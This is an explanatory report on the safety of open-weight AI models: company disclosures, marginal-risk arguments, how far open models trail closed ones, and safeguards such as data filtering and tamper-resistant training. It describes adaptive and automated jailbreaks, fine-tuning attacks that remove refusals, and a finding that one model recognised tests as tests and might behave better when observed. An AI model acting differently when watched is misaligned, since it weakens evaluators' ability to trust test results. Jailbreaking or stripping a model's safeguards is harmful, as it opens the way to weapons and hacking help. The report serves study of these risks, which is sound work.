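Meta has published detailed reports on two earlier, closed versions of Muse Spark. The *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* covers the first version, which powers the company's assistant, Meta AI. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* covers the update that Meta also offered to outside developers through an API. Muse Spark Open is the next version, 1.2. The table compares both reports with the announcement of the open release.

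| | Muse Spark and Muse Spark 1.1, closed | Muse Spark Open |
|---|---|---|
| Main safety document | A full report for each version | A model card at release, with a full report promised "soon" |
| Risks covered | Chemical and biological weapons, hacking, loss of control | "The most severe risks", according to the announcement |
| Outside testers | Apollo Research (first version), Irregular (1.1) | None named in the announcement |
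| Weaknesses Meta names | Adaptive jailbreaks, prompt injection, awareness of being tested (first version) | None in the announcement |
| Stated result | Good enough to release | Met the framework's thresholds, with "strong safeguards" |

Some of these differences are to be expected, since an announcement is shorter than a report, and Meta refers readers to the model card for detailed results. But Meta does not appear to have published the promised full report by early December, seven weeks after it published the weights. People needed the report on release day most for this open version, because Meta can't withdraw published weights, as it could a closed model, if a reader finds a mistake.

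Meta's findings about the first Muse Spark give some idea of what a full report on the open version should address. Meta found that the model complied with requests for harmful hacking less often than its competitors did, but was vulnerable to adaptive jailbreaks when working as an agent, on longer tasks with some independence. In an adaptive jailbreak, the attacker studies each refusal and adjusts the next attempt. An attacker who has downloaded the model has no account that Meta could close, and can use a program to write the attempts. Meta's extra safety training for Muse Spark Open may have reduced the weakness, but the announcement gives no figures for this.

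Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, found that the first Muse Spark recognised tests as tests more often than any model Apollo had previously examined. A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. Meta looked into this itself after Apollo's tests. If the trait survived into version 1.2, a high refusal rate in Meta's tests would be weaker evidence of how the model behaves on someone's own machine. The trait would matter less for a test of raw ability on a version trained to comply, though a model could in principle hold back there too.

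The security company Irregular tested Muse Spark 1.1 for hacking skills using two sets of private tests, which it describes in *Assessing Muse Spark 1.1 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. One set contains long attack scenarios with many stages, and the other contains shorter tasks, such as mapping a network or finding and exploiting a flaw in software. The tests are relevant to the open release of version 1.2 because it probably has at least similar skills, but they cannot show how much further an attacker could train the published model.

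Meta's announcement does not mention fine-tuned versions, so it is unclear whether the company tested them. Meta's framework commits it to considering such changes, but the evaluations it describes running before safeguards are added would cover only the removal of refusals, not training in new skills.

Meta made such training easier for Muse Spark Open. According to PyTorch, TorchTitan, a free software library for training large models, supported two kinds of further training for the model on release day. One is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of good answers. The other is reinforcement learning, which OpenAI used in its misuse training of gpt-oss. Anyone who downloads Muse Spark Open can therefore get free software of the kind OpenAI assumed its attacker would have. An attacker would still need suitable data, and the computers are expensive, especially for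 a model with 816 billion weights. Meta has good reason to supply the tools, because companies want to adapt the model to their own work, but helping users retrain a model also gives a developer a particular reason to find out what retraining can do.

### Mistral: many scores for ability, few for risk

Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models grades AI companies on how much they disclose. Its December 2025 *Mistral Transparency Report* examined Mistral Medium 3, a closed model. Mistral received one point for each item of information it had published and none for the rest.

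Twelve of the items cover risks, safeguards, protection of the weights and the way the model was released. Mistral scored one point out of twelve, for measures to stop people from stealing the model's weights. It scored zero for explaining which risks it had considered, publishing risk tests, naming outside testers, describing the safety training, showing whether that training worked, and stating what level of risk would stop a release.

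Mistral did publish capability results for Medium 3. The model's launch page gave fourteen benchmark scores, covering programming, mathematics, general knowledge, long documents and images, and showed how often human judges preferred its answers to those of competing models.

The zeros do not prove that Mistral did no safety testing. Under Stanford's rules, a company can earn the point for outside testing before release by stating that nobody outside tested the model, the point for risk thresholds by stating that it uses none, and the points for safety training by admitting that it did nothing to reduce risk. Mistral missed these points because it had not made a clear statement either way. Stanford CRFM quotes a commitment by Mistral to test its models throughout development for their ability to produce child sexual abuse material, but gave no credit for it because Mistral did not describe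 any particular measures that followed from the tests.

Stanford's sample answers show that a useful disclosure can be short. In one invented example, a company reports how often harmful requests succeed before and after safety training. For biological weapons design, the success rate falls from 62 percent to 12 percent. A customer using a closed model would care mostly about the 12 percent, but for an open model the 62 percent is at least as important, because it is closer to what people can get after removing the safety training. A company that published only the 12 percent figure would leave out much of the risk of an open release.

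Medium 3 came out in May 2025, and Stanford's grades do not cover Mistral Large 4, the flagship whose weights Mistral published in October 2026. Mistral reported how often Large 4 refuses harmful hacking requests. That figure is more specific than Google's "minimal", but like Google's result, it applies to the released model with its refusals in place.

Mistral advertises Large 4's score on finding and reproducing software flaws, so its marketing gives more information about the model's hacking ability than Google's safety section gives about Gemma 4's. The score does not show what the model could do if someone fine-tuned it for attacks, and Mistral is not known to have published anything that covers biology.

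European regulators may know more than the public about Mistral's testing. If Large 4 is above the computing threshold in the EU's AI Act, Mistral has to test it for systemic risks, even if it doesn't publish the results.

### Apertus: weapons tests without a commercial product

Money may partly explain why companies publish so little about open models. They earn less from each user of a free model, so it is natural to spend the safety budget on the products that bring in revenue. Apertus, a family of models from Swiss public institutions, suggests that there are other reasons too.

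*Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes two models released in October 2026, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing centre lead the project, which publishes the weights, training data, code and training methods, along with a charter of the values the models should follow.

Before the release, the team tested the models by hand for nine kinds of harm. These include weapons of mass destruction (such as chemical, biological and nuclear ones), hacking, help for insurgents, disinformation, bad health advice and the defamation of private individuals. Another is an attacker hiding instructions in a picture or recording, which is specific to models that accept images and sound. The report also covers automated safety tests, refusals of harmless requests and evaluation by people outside the project.

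These manual tests were probably much less thorough than OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, since the appendix describing them covers all nine harms in about three pages. Xu and colleagues also concede that fully open models are less capable than the best models released with only their weights, so they could have argued, as one might for Gemma, that their models were too weak to need testing for weapons.

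The EU's rules for the most powerful models probably did not require the tests either. The 70-billion-parameter model was trained on about 15 trillion tokens for its first version and about 2 trillion more for its second. At six operations per parameter per token, that is roughly 7 × 10^24 operations, below the AI Act's threshold of 10^25. The later stages of training would have to add about 40 percent to reach it.

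Apertus is also easier for outsiders to check. Xu and colleagues published the software for their automated evaluations, so anyone who doubts a score can rerun the test. They also released copies of the models from several stages of training, including the base versions and versions from before the final training on values. Researchers can compare these copies to see how much of a model's good behaviour comes from the last stages, and what it could do without them. An attacker can download the early copies too, but anyone able to use them could probably also fine-tune the refusals out of the finished model.

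## Judging a release against models already available

A model's score on a hacking or biology test gives some idea of what it could help an attacker do, but not of how much would change if a company published it, because attackers may already have something as good. The absolute risk of a release is the harm the model makes possible, whatever else is available. Its marginal risk is the harm it adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow. If ten downloadable models can already help a novice grow a dangerous bacterium, an eleventh has a high absolute risk but probably a low marginal one.

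*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, summarises an influential method for assessing marginal risk. The assessor describes the threat, works out how serious it is without open models, and lists the existing defences. The assessor then presents evidence of what risk the release would add, judges how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties. The researchers who proposed the method also reviewed earlier work on the dangers of open models and often found the evidence lacking.

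Companies can use marginal risk to argue for publishing a model:

1. Attackers can already get a model of similar ability.
2. The new model would give them little more.
3. A small gain for attackers means a small increase in harm.
4. Publishing the model therefore adds little harm.

OpenAI relied on this argument for gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues gave comparison with existing models more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because the company could do little once the weights were out. They found that on most of their biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as the released gpt-oss did without web access. Google has not publicly applied the argument to a particular Gemma model, but Google DeepMind's framework lets the company count the availability of similar, poorly protected public models in favour of a release.

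### Can attackers already get a similar model?

How much risk a release appears to add depends on which existing model the company compares it with. An open model that is only as capable as a closed one can still give attackers something new, because the developer cannot monitor downloaded copies.

OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o3 illustrates the difference. Wallace and colleagues treated a version of o3 trained to comply with every request as an upper limit on what someone could get from o3 by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking questions. The public never had that version, so if gpt-oss had matched it exactly, attackers would have gained a model that did reliably and privately what o3 did, at best, with workarounds.

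Google's wording is better on this point because it refers to similarly capable models with "few mitigations", which would exclude a closed model that is closely monitored.

Some open models already available have safeguards that are easy to bypass. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model, occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past this by asking a few more times. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, while the same tricks failed against Anthropic's protected Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic,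 which competes with Z.ai, but their finding is consistent with AISI's.

For some attackers, privacy may matter more than having the best model. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* compares an earlier Z.ai model with Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger hacking model that Anthropic had released only to selected defenders. Saxe argues that criminals need help with many parts of their work, and that a model they run themselves could manage a break-in from start to finish with little supervision.

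### Does the new model add only a little?

Companies usually use test scores to compare a release with models already available. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they treated scores as the only measure of what gpt-oss added, and that other differences could matter, such as how easy a model is to run and fine-tune or how often it invents facts.

Comparing models by score alone misses the effect of size. On Arena, Gemma 4 was level with a Qwen model that had nearly thirteen times as many weights. Gemma 4 runs on an ordinary workstation, so its release made that level of ability available to many more people.

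Price is another point of comparison between a new release and the models already available. AISI compared the cost of using different models on hacking tasks that the models could solve every time. At advertised prices, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. Checking 400 programs for flaws of that difficulty would cost about $5,000 with the first model and $112 with the second. Prices also keep falling. According to Mozilla, the price of using the cheapest model at GPT-4's level fell by a factor of about 60 in under four years.

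Ordinary developers seem to care about these practical matters at least as much as about how well a model performs. In Mozilla's survey, 27 percent named computing costs as a challenge with open models, 23 percent named the complexity of running them, and 17 percent named poor performance. The survey did not cover criminals, but they face similar computing costs and technical problems.

These factors can also make a release less dangerous than you would expect from its scores. A model with 816 billion weights, such as Muse Spark Open, is too large to run on a laptop, so someone who has only a laptop and wants to avoid the companies that host the model can't use it.

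Even where scores are a fair measure, an average can hide an important exception. On TroubleshootingBench, which tests whether a model can find errors in unpublished laboratory protocols, gpt-oss beat all the rival open models by more than chance would explain. Wallace and colleagues still called the overall marginal risk minimal, partly because the rivals did about as well on the other tests. But novices need the most help working out why an experiment has failed, so a gain in troubleshooting could matter more than an equal gain elsewhere.

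### Does a small gain in ability mean a small gain in harm?

A model that is only slightly better than those already available often adds little risk, but not when an attack consists of many steps that all have to succeed. One of AISI's tests is a simulated break-in to a company network with 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. If a model completes each step with probability p, independently of the others, and any failure ends the attack, its chance of completing the whole attack is p^32. That is about 19 percent at p = 0.95 and about 52 percent at p = 0.98, so an improvement of three percentage points per step nearly triples the chance of success.

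Real attackers can retry a failed step, so the effect is usually weaker than this. And if the hardest part of growing a pathogen is handling the equipment, a model that writes slightly better instructions may add almost no risk.

### How small steps add up

Even if each release adds only a little, a series of them can add a lot. Suppose a model is dangerous if it scores 70 or more on some test, and the best open model scores 55. Companies agree to publish a new model only if it scores no more than 3 points above the best one already available. If each release adds the full 3 points, the fifth will score 70 and be dangerous, even though every company followed the rule.

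The rule failed because each release became the starting point for the next. If the companies had measured every model against the original 55, they would have stopped at 58. They could also have kept the 3-point rule and added a fixed limit below 70.

Measurement error makes the problem worse. Some of OpenAI's tests had margins of error of several points, so a company might find no clear difference between a model that scores 58 and one that scores 55. Each of the five could truthfully report that its model was not measurably more dangerous than the one before it.

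Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index of general ability. Scores on this index show a similar pattern.

| Chinese open-weight model | Released | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 142.2 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | July 2025 | 145.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 |
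| GLM-5.1 | early April 2026 | 149.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | late April 2026 | 151.6 |

The scores rise by more than nine points in total, although no step is larger than four points and the uncertainty range around most of the scores is nine to eleven points wide. OpenAI's o3, the closed model that helped to justify the release of gpt-oss, scores 147.3, so open models had probably overtaken it by early 2026. The index measures general ability, not danger, but each of these models would have been approved if it had been compared only with the one before.

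Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of open releases could raise risk "to high or critical levels" without any clear jump, and ask developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" problem and recommends that companies or regulators first decide how much total risk is tolerable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further, calling the comparison of each open-weight release with the previous one a "slippery slope" because nobody can withdraw the earlier models if the comparison turns out to be wrong.

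Other industries also judge new systems against old ones. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites a European transport rule that requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as existing ones. But AI developers lack the fairly stable standard for comparison that railways have. Some compare a new model with human performance, others with their own last model or a competitor's. A new train also typically replaces an old one, while a new open model adds to those people can already download.

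OpenAI and Google are partly protected against a drifting baseline, because their weapons thresholds use fixed baselines that a rival's release does not change. But both companies can take rivals into account later, when they decide which safeguards a dangerous model needs.

The level at which danger begins can also change. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* points out that better defences could keep marginal risk low even as models improve. If defenders raised the danger level in the example from 70 to 75, the seventh release would be the first to cross it. That delay of two releases may not be long at the present pace.

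### How far open models trail closed ones

A company that relies on the marginal-risk argument needs to know how good the best open models are. Epoch AI, Mozilla and AISI have each estimated how many months these models trail the best closed ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch's separate estimate for hacking, based on a version of Epoch's index that covers only security tests.

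| Estimate | What it covers | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Mozilla's estimate uses METR data on the length of tasks, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. For closed models, this length doubles about every 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months therefore means the best closed model can handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as the best open one. When the best closed model can handle 12-hour tasks, the best open one can handle tasks of about 7 hours.

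By Mozilla's figures, the task length for open models doubles every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Epoch's estimates give little support for that projection, since the general gap grew slightly between October 2025 and May 2026.

AISI found that open models lagged closed ones in hacking ability by 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, and that the gap has since narrowed. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model released four months earlier on short tasks. On longer simulated attacks, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI did not try hard to get the best performance out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

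A model that is only a few months behind can still be much less capable. In July, British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that it scored 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent. Closed models had improved unusually quickly that spring. According to CAISI, the American government's testing centre, K3 was still better at hacking than GLM-5.2, the best open model a month earlier.

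The open models then made up much of that ground. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put GLM-5.3 at 160 on Epoch's hacking index in October, just below two closed models from April, GPT-5.5 (162) and Mythos Preview (165). The best closed models had reached 171 by then. Mantell and Stewart caution that some scores rest on only a few tests. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that an open model whose weights came out in November equalled a closed model from June on three new simulated networks. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held while the hacking ability available to everyone has risen.

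None of these estimates covers biology, and AISI warns against applying its results to other skills. So a company cannot assume that open models trail by the same amount in biology.

### What the gap means for a company past a threshold

OpenAI released Astra in September 2026. If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, an open model with similar hacking skills will appear between January and April 2027. Keeping Astra closed can delay the spread of those skills but probably cannot prevent it.

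The delay can still be valuable. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and Fasano and colleagues report that defenders with access found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. They say GLM-5.3, which they consider similarly able to build complete attacks, arrived about five months after the announcement. If Anthropic had published the weights in April, attackers and defenders would have started at the same time. How much the head start helped depends on how many flaws defenders fixed before attackers could find them.

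The gap also limits how long a safety threshold stays strict. At the present pace, a comparable open model could give OpenAI or Google grounds to relax its safeguards less than a year after its model crossed the threshold. To make its threshold last longer, a company would need a limit that doesn't depend on rivals' releases, such as the one in METR's template.

The marginal risk argument is stronger for models well behind the best open ones. Muse Spark Open trails the leading Chinese open models in Lambert's ranking, so Meta could reasonably claim that it gave most attackers little they didn't already have. Meta would still have to check the model's biology and hacking skills separately, because a general ranking could fail to reflect strength in either area.

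### Is it futile to withhold models?

Hedlin argues against withholding models on the grounds that Chinese models would fill the gap. He adds that the US and Chinese governments could agree on safety standards more easily if both countries had leading open models, since each would be giving up something comparable. He wants the US government to commit tens of billions of dollars to pay developers whose open models meet set safety and performance standards.

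Google makes a milder version of the same point in its framework, writing that some safeguards protect society only if all relevant organisations adopt similar ones. Google presents this as a reason for the whole industry to act, but a company could also use it to excuse doing less.

Others support open models because they help defenders. Baptista and Chen reported that when Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it argued that small security teams and volunteers who maintain free software should have advanced tools too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that systems that stop one attack can help stop millions more. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers can already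 find many of the same flaws without these models, which would make any single release less important.

Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, replied in The Next Web that Delangue's claim was overstated. He said hospitals cannot change their methods in a week, as ransomware gangs can. Three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also warned about open models with hacking skills near the state of the art.

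The claim that withholding is futile assumes that Chinese companies will publish whatever they build. They have published a great deal so far, but they also decide how and when to release their models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of its hacking ability, giving access only to selected security partners in the meantime. Two weeks is short compared with the months that Anthropic gave defenders, and Z.ai then released the weights under a permissive licence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says the episode "lent both sides credibility".

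Lambert, a supporter of open models, reconsidered his position in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) after a wave of critical software flaws came to light in October. He thought the risks of AI hacking had begun to materialise, but he also saw the rush to repair the flaws as a sign that the system was working. The disclosures alone do not show how much open models contributed, because closed models find flaws too.

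Much of the disagreement depends on whether a model is better or worse than the best open one. If a company withholds a model that is weaker in every dangerous skill and no easier to run, it prevents little harm. If it publishes a stronger model, it gives attackers capabilities they could not otherwise have had for months and raises the baseline for every later release. That makes Hedlin's proposal hard to carry out. American open models need to be about as good as the Chinese ones to replace them, and they would make the world safer only if their safeguards were also harder to remove.

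## Safeguards built into the weights

Some safeguards are trained into a model, so they are included when its weights are released. Developers can leave hazardous material out of the training text, train the model to refuse harmful requests, and try to make both measures hard to undo through fine-tuning. They also publish separate filter models that others can run alongside an open model.

### What OpenAI took out of gpt-oss's training data

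A model trained without text about a pathogen should give a novice little information about it, even if someone has removed the model's refusals. According to Wallace and colleagues, OpenAI applied this idea to gpt-oss by reusing the filters from GPT-4o, an older closed model, to screen out hazardous text, especially on biosecurity. It also cut several biology datasets by about half.

The halving seems to have made little difference. OpenAI's closed o4-mini, which had no such cut, scores about the same as gpt-oss on general tests. If the halving had worked, gpt-oss should have scored lower on biology tests, but the two models scored about the same once the researchers had trained both not to refuse.

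Wallace and colleagues conclude that the filtering brought no easy gains, but they see a possible benefit in that if gpt-oss lost little when OpenAI removed half the text, an attacker may gain little by putting it back. That seems plausible for ordinary biology, but the comparison tested only the effect of removing that half, not the effect of the filters from GPT-4o. An attacker might gain more from what those filters removed.

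It is not very surprising that halving had so little effect. Suppose a fact appears in 200 documents and a model needs to see it 20 times to learn it. The model would still learn the fact if the developer removed 100 of the documents. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove more than 90% of them.

### A much stricter filter

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried something closer to complete removal in *Deep Ignorance*. The team, from the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, trained several models from scratch, varying only how strictly they filtered the training data. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens of text.

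The filter started with a list of technical terms that another AI model had compiled from about 24,000 papers on risky areas of biology. In the strict version, the team discarded every document that contained two or more of the terms, about 8 percent of the main training set. In a milder version, the team ran a small classifier on the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training.

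The team tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46 percent of the questions right, so the team removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On a version that did not show the answer options together, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their general knowledge.

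The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text it had filtered out. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens. Earlier defences, which developers add after the main training, had typically failed within a few hundred steps. One of them, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics. It quickly stopped working even when the team fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The same fine-tuning did not give the filtered models the knowledge they lacked.

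The most obvious reason this worked and OpenAI's halving did not is that O'Brien and colleagues were stricter. They removed nearly everything that used the field's vocabulary, including many harmless documents. But the two experiments differ in other ways. The larger gpt-oss has about 17 times as many weights as their model and may learn a fact from fewer mentions. In OpenAI's tests, models also have to find faults in experiments, where good general reasoning can partly make up for missing facts.

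Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) discuss both results in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* and suspect that a filter's details matter a great deal. They add that precise comparisons are difficult because developers often don't report how much data they removed. OpenAI's "about half" is more than most companies disclose, but it applies to "several" unnamed datasets.

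### Where filtering stops working

A filtered model can still use a text that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when allowed to read the relevant abstract before answering. This matters for a model like gpt-oss, which OpenAI trained to search the web. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied text.

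This may be less serious than it sounds, because someone who can find the right paper can also read it without a model. But a novice may not know which paper to look for. Human experts search their own field better than outsiders do. The same could be true of models, but according to Casper and colleagues, nobody has tested this directly in large ones.

Filtering works best against dangers that depend on precise facts found in a small share of documents. It does not reliably make a model less toxic or less willing to comply with harmful requests, since neither depends on specialist knowledge. Hacking is an even harder case because defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge, and Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate what each side needs. A strict filter would also remove a selling point for companies such as Mistral, which advertises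 Large 4's skill at finding software flaws.

The resistance's cost to an attacker is also unclear. The 10,000-step attack took 17 hours on two Nvidia chips, and renting them for that long would cost roughly $100. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands, and they expect getting good data to be the main obstacle. WMDP's datasets and tests, which are deliberately fairly harmless, cost more than $200,000 to make.

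In some fields, the data that developers filter out is freely available. Filtering is the usual safeguard for AI models that work with genes and proteins instead of words. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Evo 2, whose developers left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data. Public databases hold many such genomes, and other researchers have fine-tuned Evo 2 on them, which improved some of its risky abilities.

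### Finer filters and active suppression

Two studies from 2026 improve on filtering whole documents. Both tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping knowledge of related biology.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes removing individual tokens from the training data, so a long article with one medical paragraph would lose only that paragraph. In the largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, this reduced medical skill to that of an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. Filtering whole documents reduced it only to that of a model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing. Both methods worked better on larger models, which is encouraging, though the largest was still much smaller than gpt-oss.

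The study also found that the models with token filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did. This eases the concern that a model trained without material on a subject might fail to recognise questions it should refuse.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a model on text with medical documents filtered out. After every 50 steps, they also showed it some of the removed documents and adjusted its weights to make it worse at predicting them. They then measured how much medical text an attacker would need for fine-tuning before the model could predict such text as well as one trained without filtering.

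For a model with about 1 billion weights, the attacker needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times the 0.10 million needed after document filtering alone. Removing the knowledge after training raised the number only 1.5 times. Performance also fell somewhat outside the targeted knowledge, more in biology than in other subjects.

Still, at the speed of the attack in *Deep Ignorance*, one chip would process 2.09 million tokens in only about 15 minutes. Ordinary filtering failed after 0.10 million tokens in this study but withstood 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, most likely because the studies measured different things. A model can quickly learn to predict the style and vocabulary of medical articles without learning the specific facts that *Deep Ignorance* tested. The models in this study were also smaller, so a filtered model had less medical knowledge to learn before it matched the unfiltered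 one.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) constructs a theoretical case in which a model that was never trained on a dataset recovers the missing ability in a single step of fine-tuning. Real models may seldom behave like this, but a developer cannot infer from good data filtering alone that the ability will stay missing, and has to test the model by attacking it.

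### How well Gemma's refusals hold

Refusal training rewards a model for declining harmful requests but leaves its knowledge in place. OpenAI also teaches its reasoning models its written safety rules, so they can work out whether a new kind of request breaks one.

Google's Gemma family offers a rare chance to track refusals over several generations of open models. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) used a program that invents jailbreaks, varies and combines them, and keeps the best of each kind. A second AI model judged the answers. In the version revised in November 2026, an attack counts as successful only if the model complies and the answer is harmful.

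| Successful attacks | Gemma 1, 7 billion | Gemma 2, 9 billion | Gemma 3, 12 billion | Gemma 4, 31 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Chemical and biological | 13.0% | 7.4% | 15.7% | 0.0% |
| Cybercrime | 70.4% | 47.2% | 83.3% | 1.9% |
| Misinformation | 7.4% | 16.7% | 79.6% | 52.8% |

The overall success rate rose by 14.7 percentage points from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, then fell by 21.3 points to 12.3 percent for Gemma 4. Mitra suspects that adding image input disrupted Gemma 3's safety training, but Gemma 4 also accepts images and had the lowest rate of all. A change in the training recipe could also explain Gemma 3's higher rate.

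Mitra ran the search only three times per model, too few for statistical significance, although every run on Gemma 3 produced a higher rate than any run on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. The judge's labels are another weakness, since a larger model rechecked 46 answers labeled harmful and confirmed 34. The models also got larger with each generation, so the study cannot separate the effects of better safety training from those of size.

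Even so, the study provides some of the detail missing from Google's phrase "minimal policy violations". It supports Google's claim of major improvement over Gemma 3, at least for weapons and cybercrime. The remaining weakness is mostly in misinformation, which the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* does not list as forbidden content, so Gemma 4 may mainly resist what Google trained it to resist.

Jailbreaks that the program had developed against Gemma 3 worked on Gemma 4 only 2.4 percent of the time, but the improvement doesn't protect copies of Gemma 3, which attackers can keep using. The low success rate also applies only to Gemma 4 as Google published it, because anyone with the weights can remove the model's refusals.

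### Training a model to resist tampering

Researchers have been trying for several years to make refusals harder to remove. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced an early method, TAR, in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. During safety training, the developer repeatedly simulates someone fine-tuning the model for harm and adjusts the weights so that the attempt fails. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that the safeguards survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning and that the model kept its harmless skills.

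Casper and colleagues note that inventors of such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but independent testers usually break the defences within several hundred steps. Inventors have to guess which attacks to defend against, so an attacker can pick one they did not try.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defences, against the same nine kinds of attack, with many settings for each. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its score on a general knowledge test, since a broken model is little use to a criminal even if it agrees to everything. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means full and convincing help with harmful requests, every model scored at least 0.74 under the attack that worked best against it.

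TAR did lower the worst score by 0.12, but even before any attack, the defended model scored about 18 percent on the general knowledge test, compared with 45 percent for the original. With a drop that large, few customers would choose the defended version.

Some defences worked against weaker attacks. Hossain and colleagues limited one attack to 64 training steps and made only 2 percent of its examples harmful. A carefully tuned defence called Booster then cut the resulting score for one Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, no setting of Booster kept any of the tested models below 0.82. Such methods might help a business that accidentally weakens a model's refusals while fine-tuning it for office work, but they would not stop someone who is trying to remove the refusals.

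Another approach is to finish training a model, test it, and then remove any dangerous skills the tests find. This would suit developers because they would not have to change the expensive main training. Proud and Fram (2026) tried several ways of doing this in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*. They work at Reflection, the developer of Beam, so they had a use for a method that worked.

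In one experiment, researchers tried to make a model forget the programming language Perl while keeping its skill in other languages. Editing the whole model at once usually damaged neighbouring skills or made its Perl ability collapse too suddenly to stop at the right point. Gentler edits to a single layer left the other skills intact, but the model regained at least half of its lost Perl ability after training on eight examples.

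Proud and Fram also trained models to withstand one way of switching off refusals. Under that attack, these models still refused at least 89 percent of the time, while models with ordinary refusal training stopped refusing entirely. But fine-tuning defeated both kinds of training within eight steps, the first point they measured. They conclude that removing skills after training "cannot carry an open-weight safety case on its own today".

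Rounding also erased some very small edits when the models were saved. Developers often train with very precise numbers and publish rounded ones to save space. In one set of runs, the measured effect on Perl was between two and seven times smaller in the saved copy than in the model during training. A developer that tests only the unrounded model could therefore overestimate the protection in the files it publishes.

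### Filter models for others to run

OpenAI and Google have also published models that check text or images for harmful content. A business that runs an open model can use one of these to filter requests to it, much as OpenAI and Google do for their own products.

Most such filters learn from thousands of labelled examples, without access to the rule behind the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that instead takes a user's written policy along with the text to check, reasons about whether the text breaks the policy, and reports its conclusion. A gaming forum could ban posts about cheating and change the rule the next day without retraining the model.

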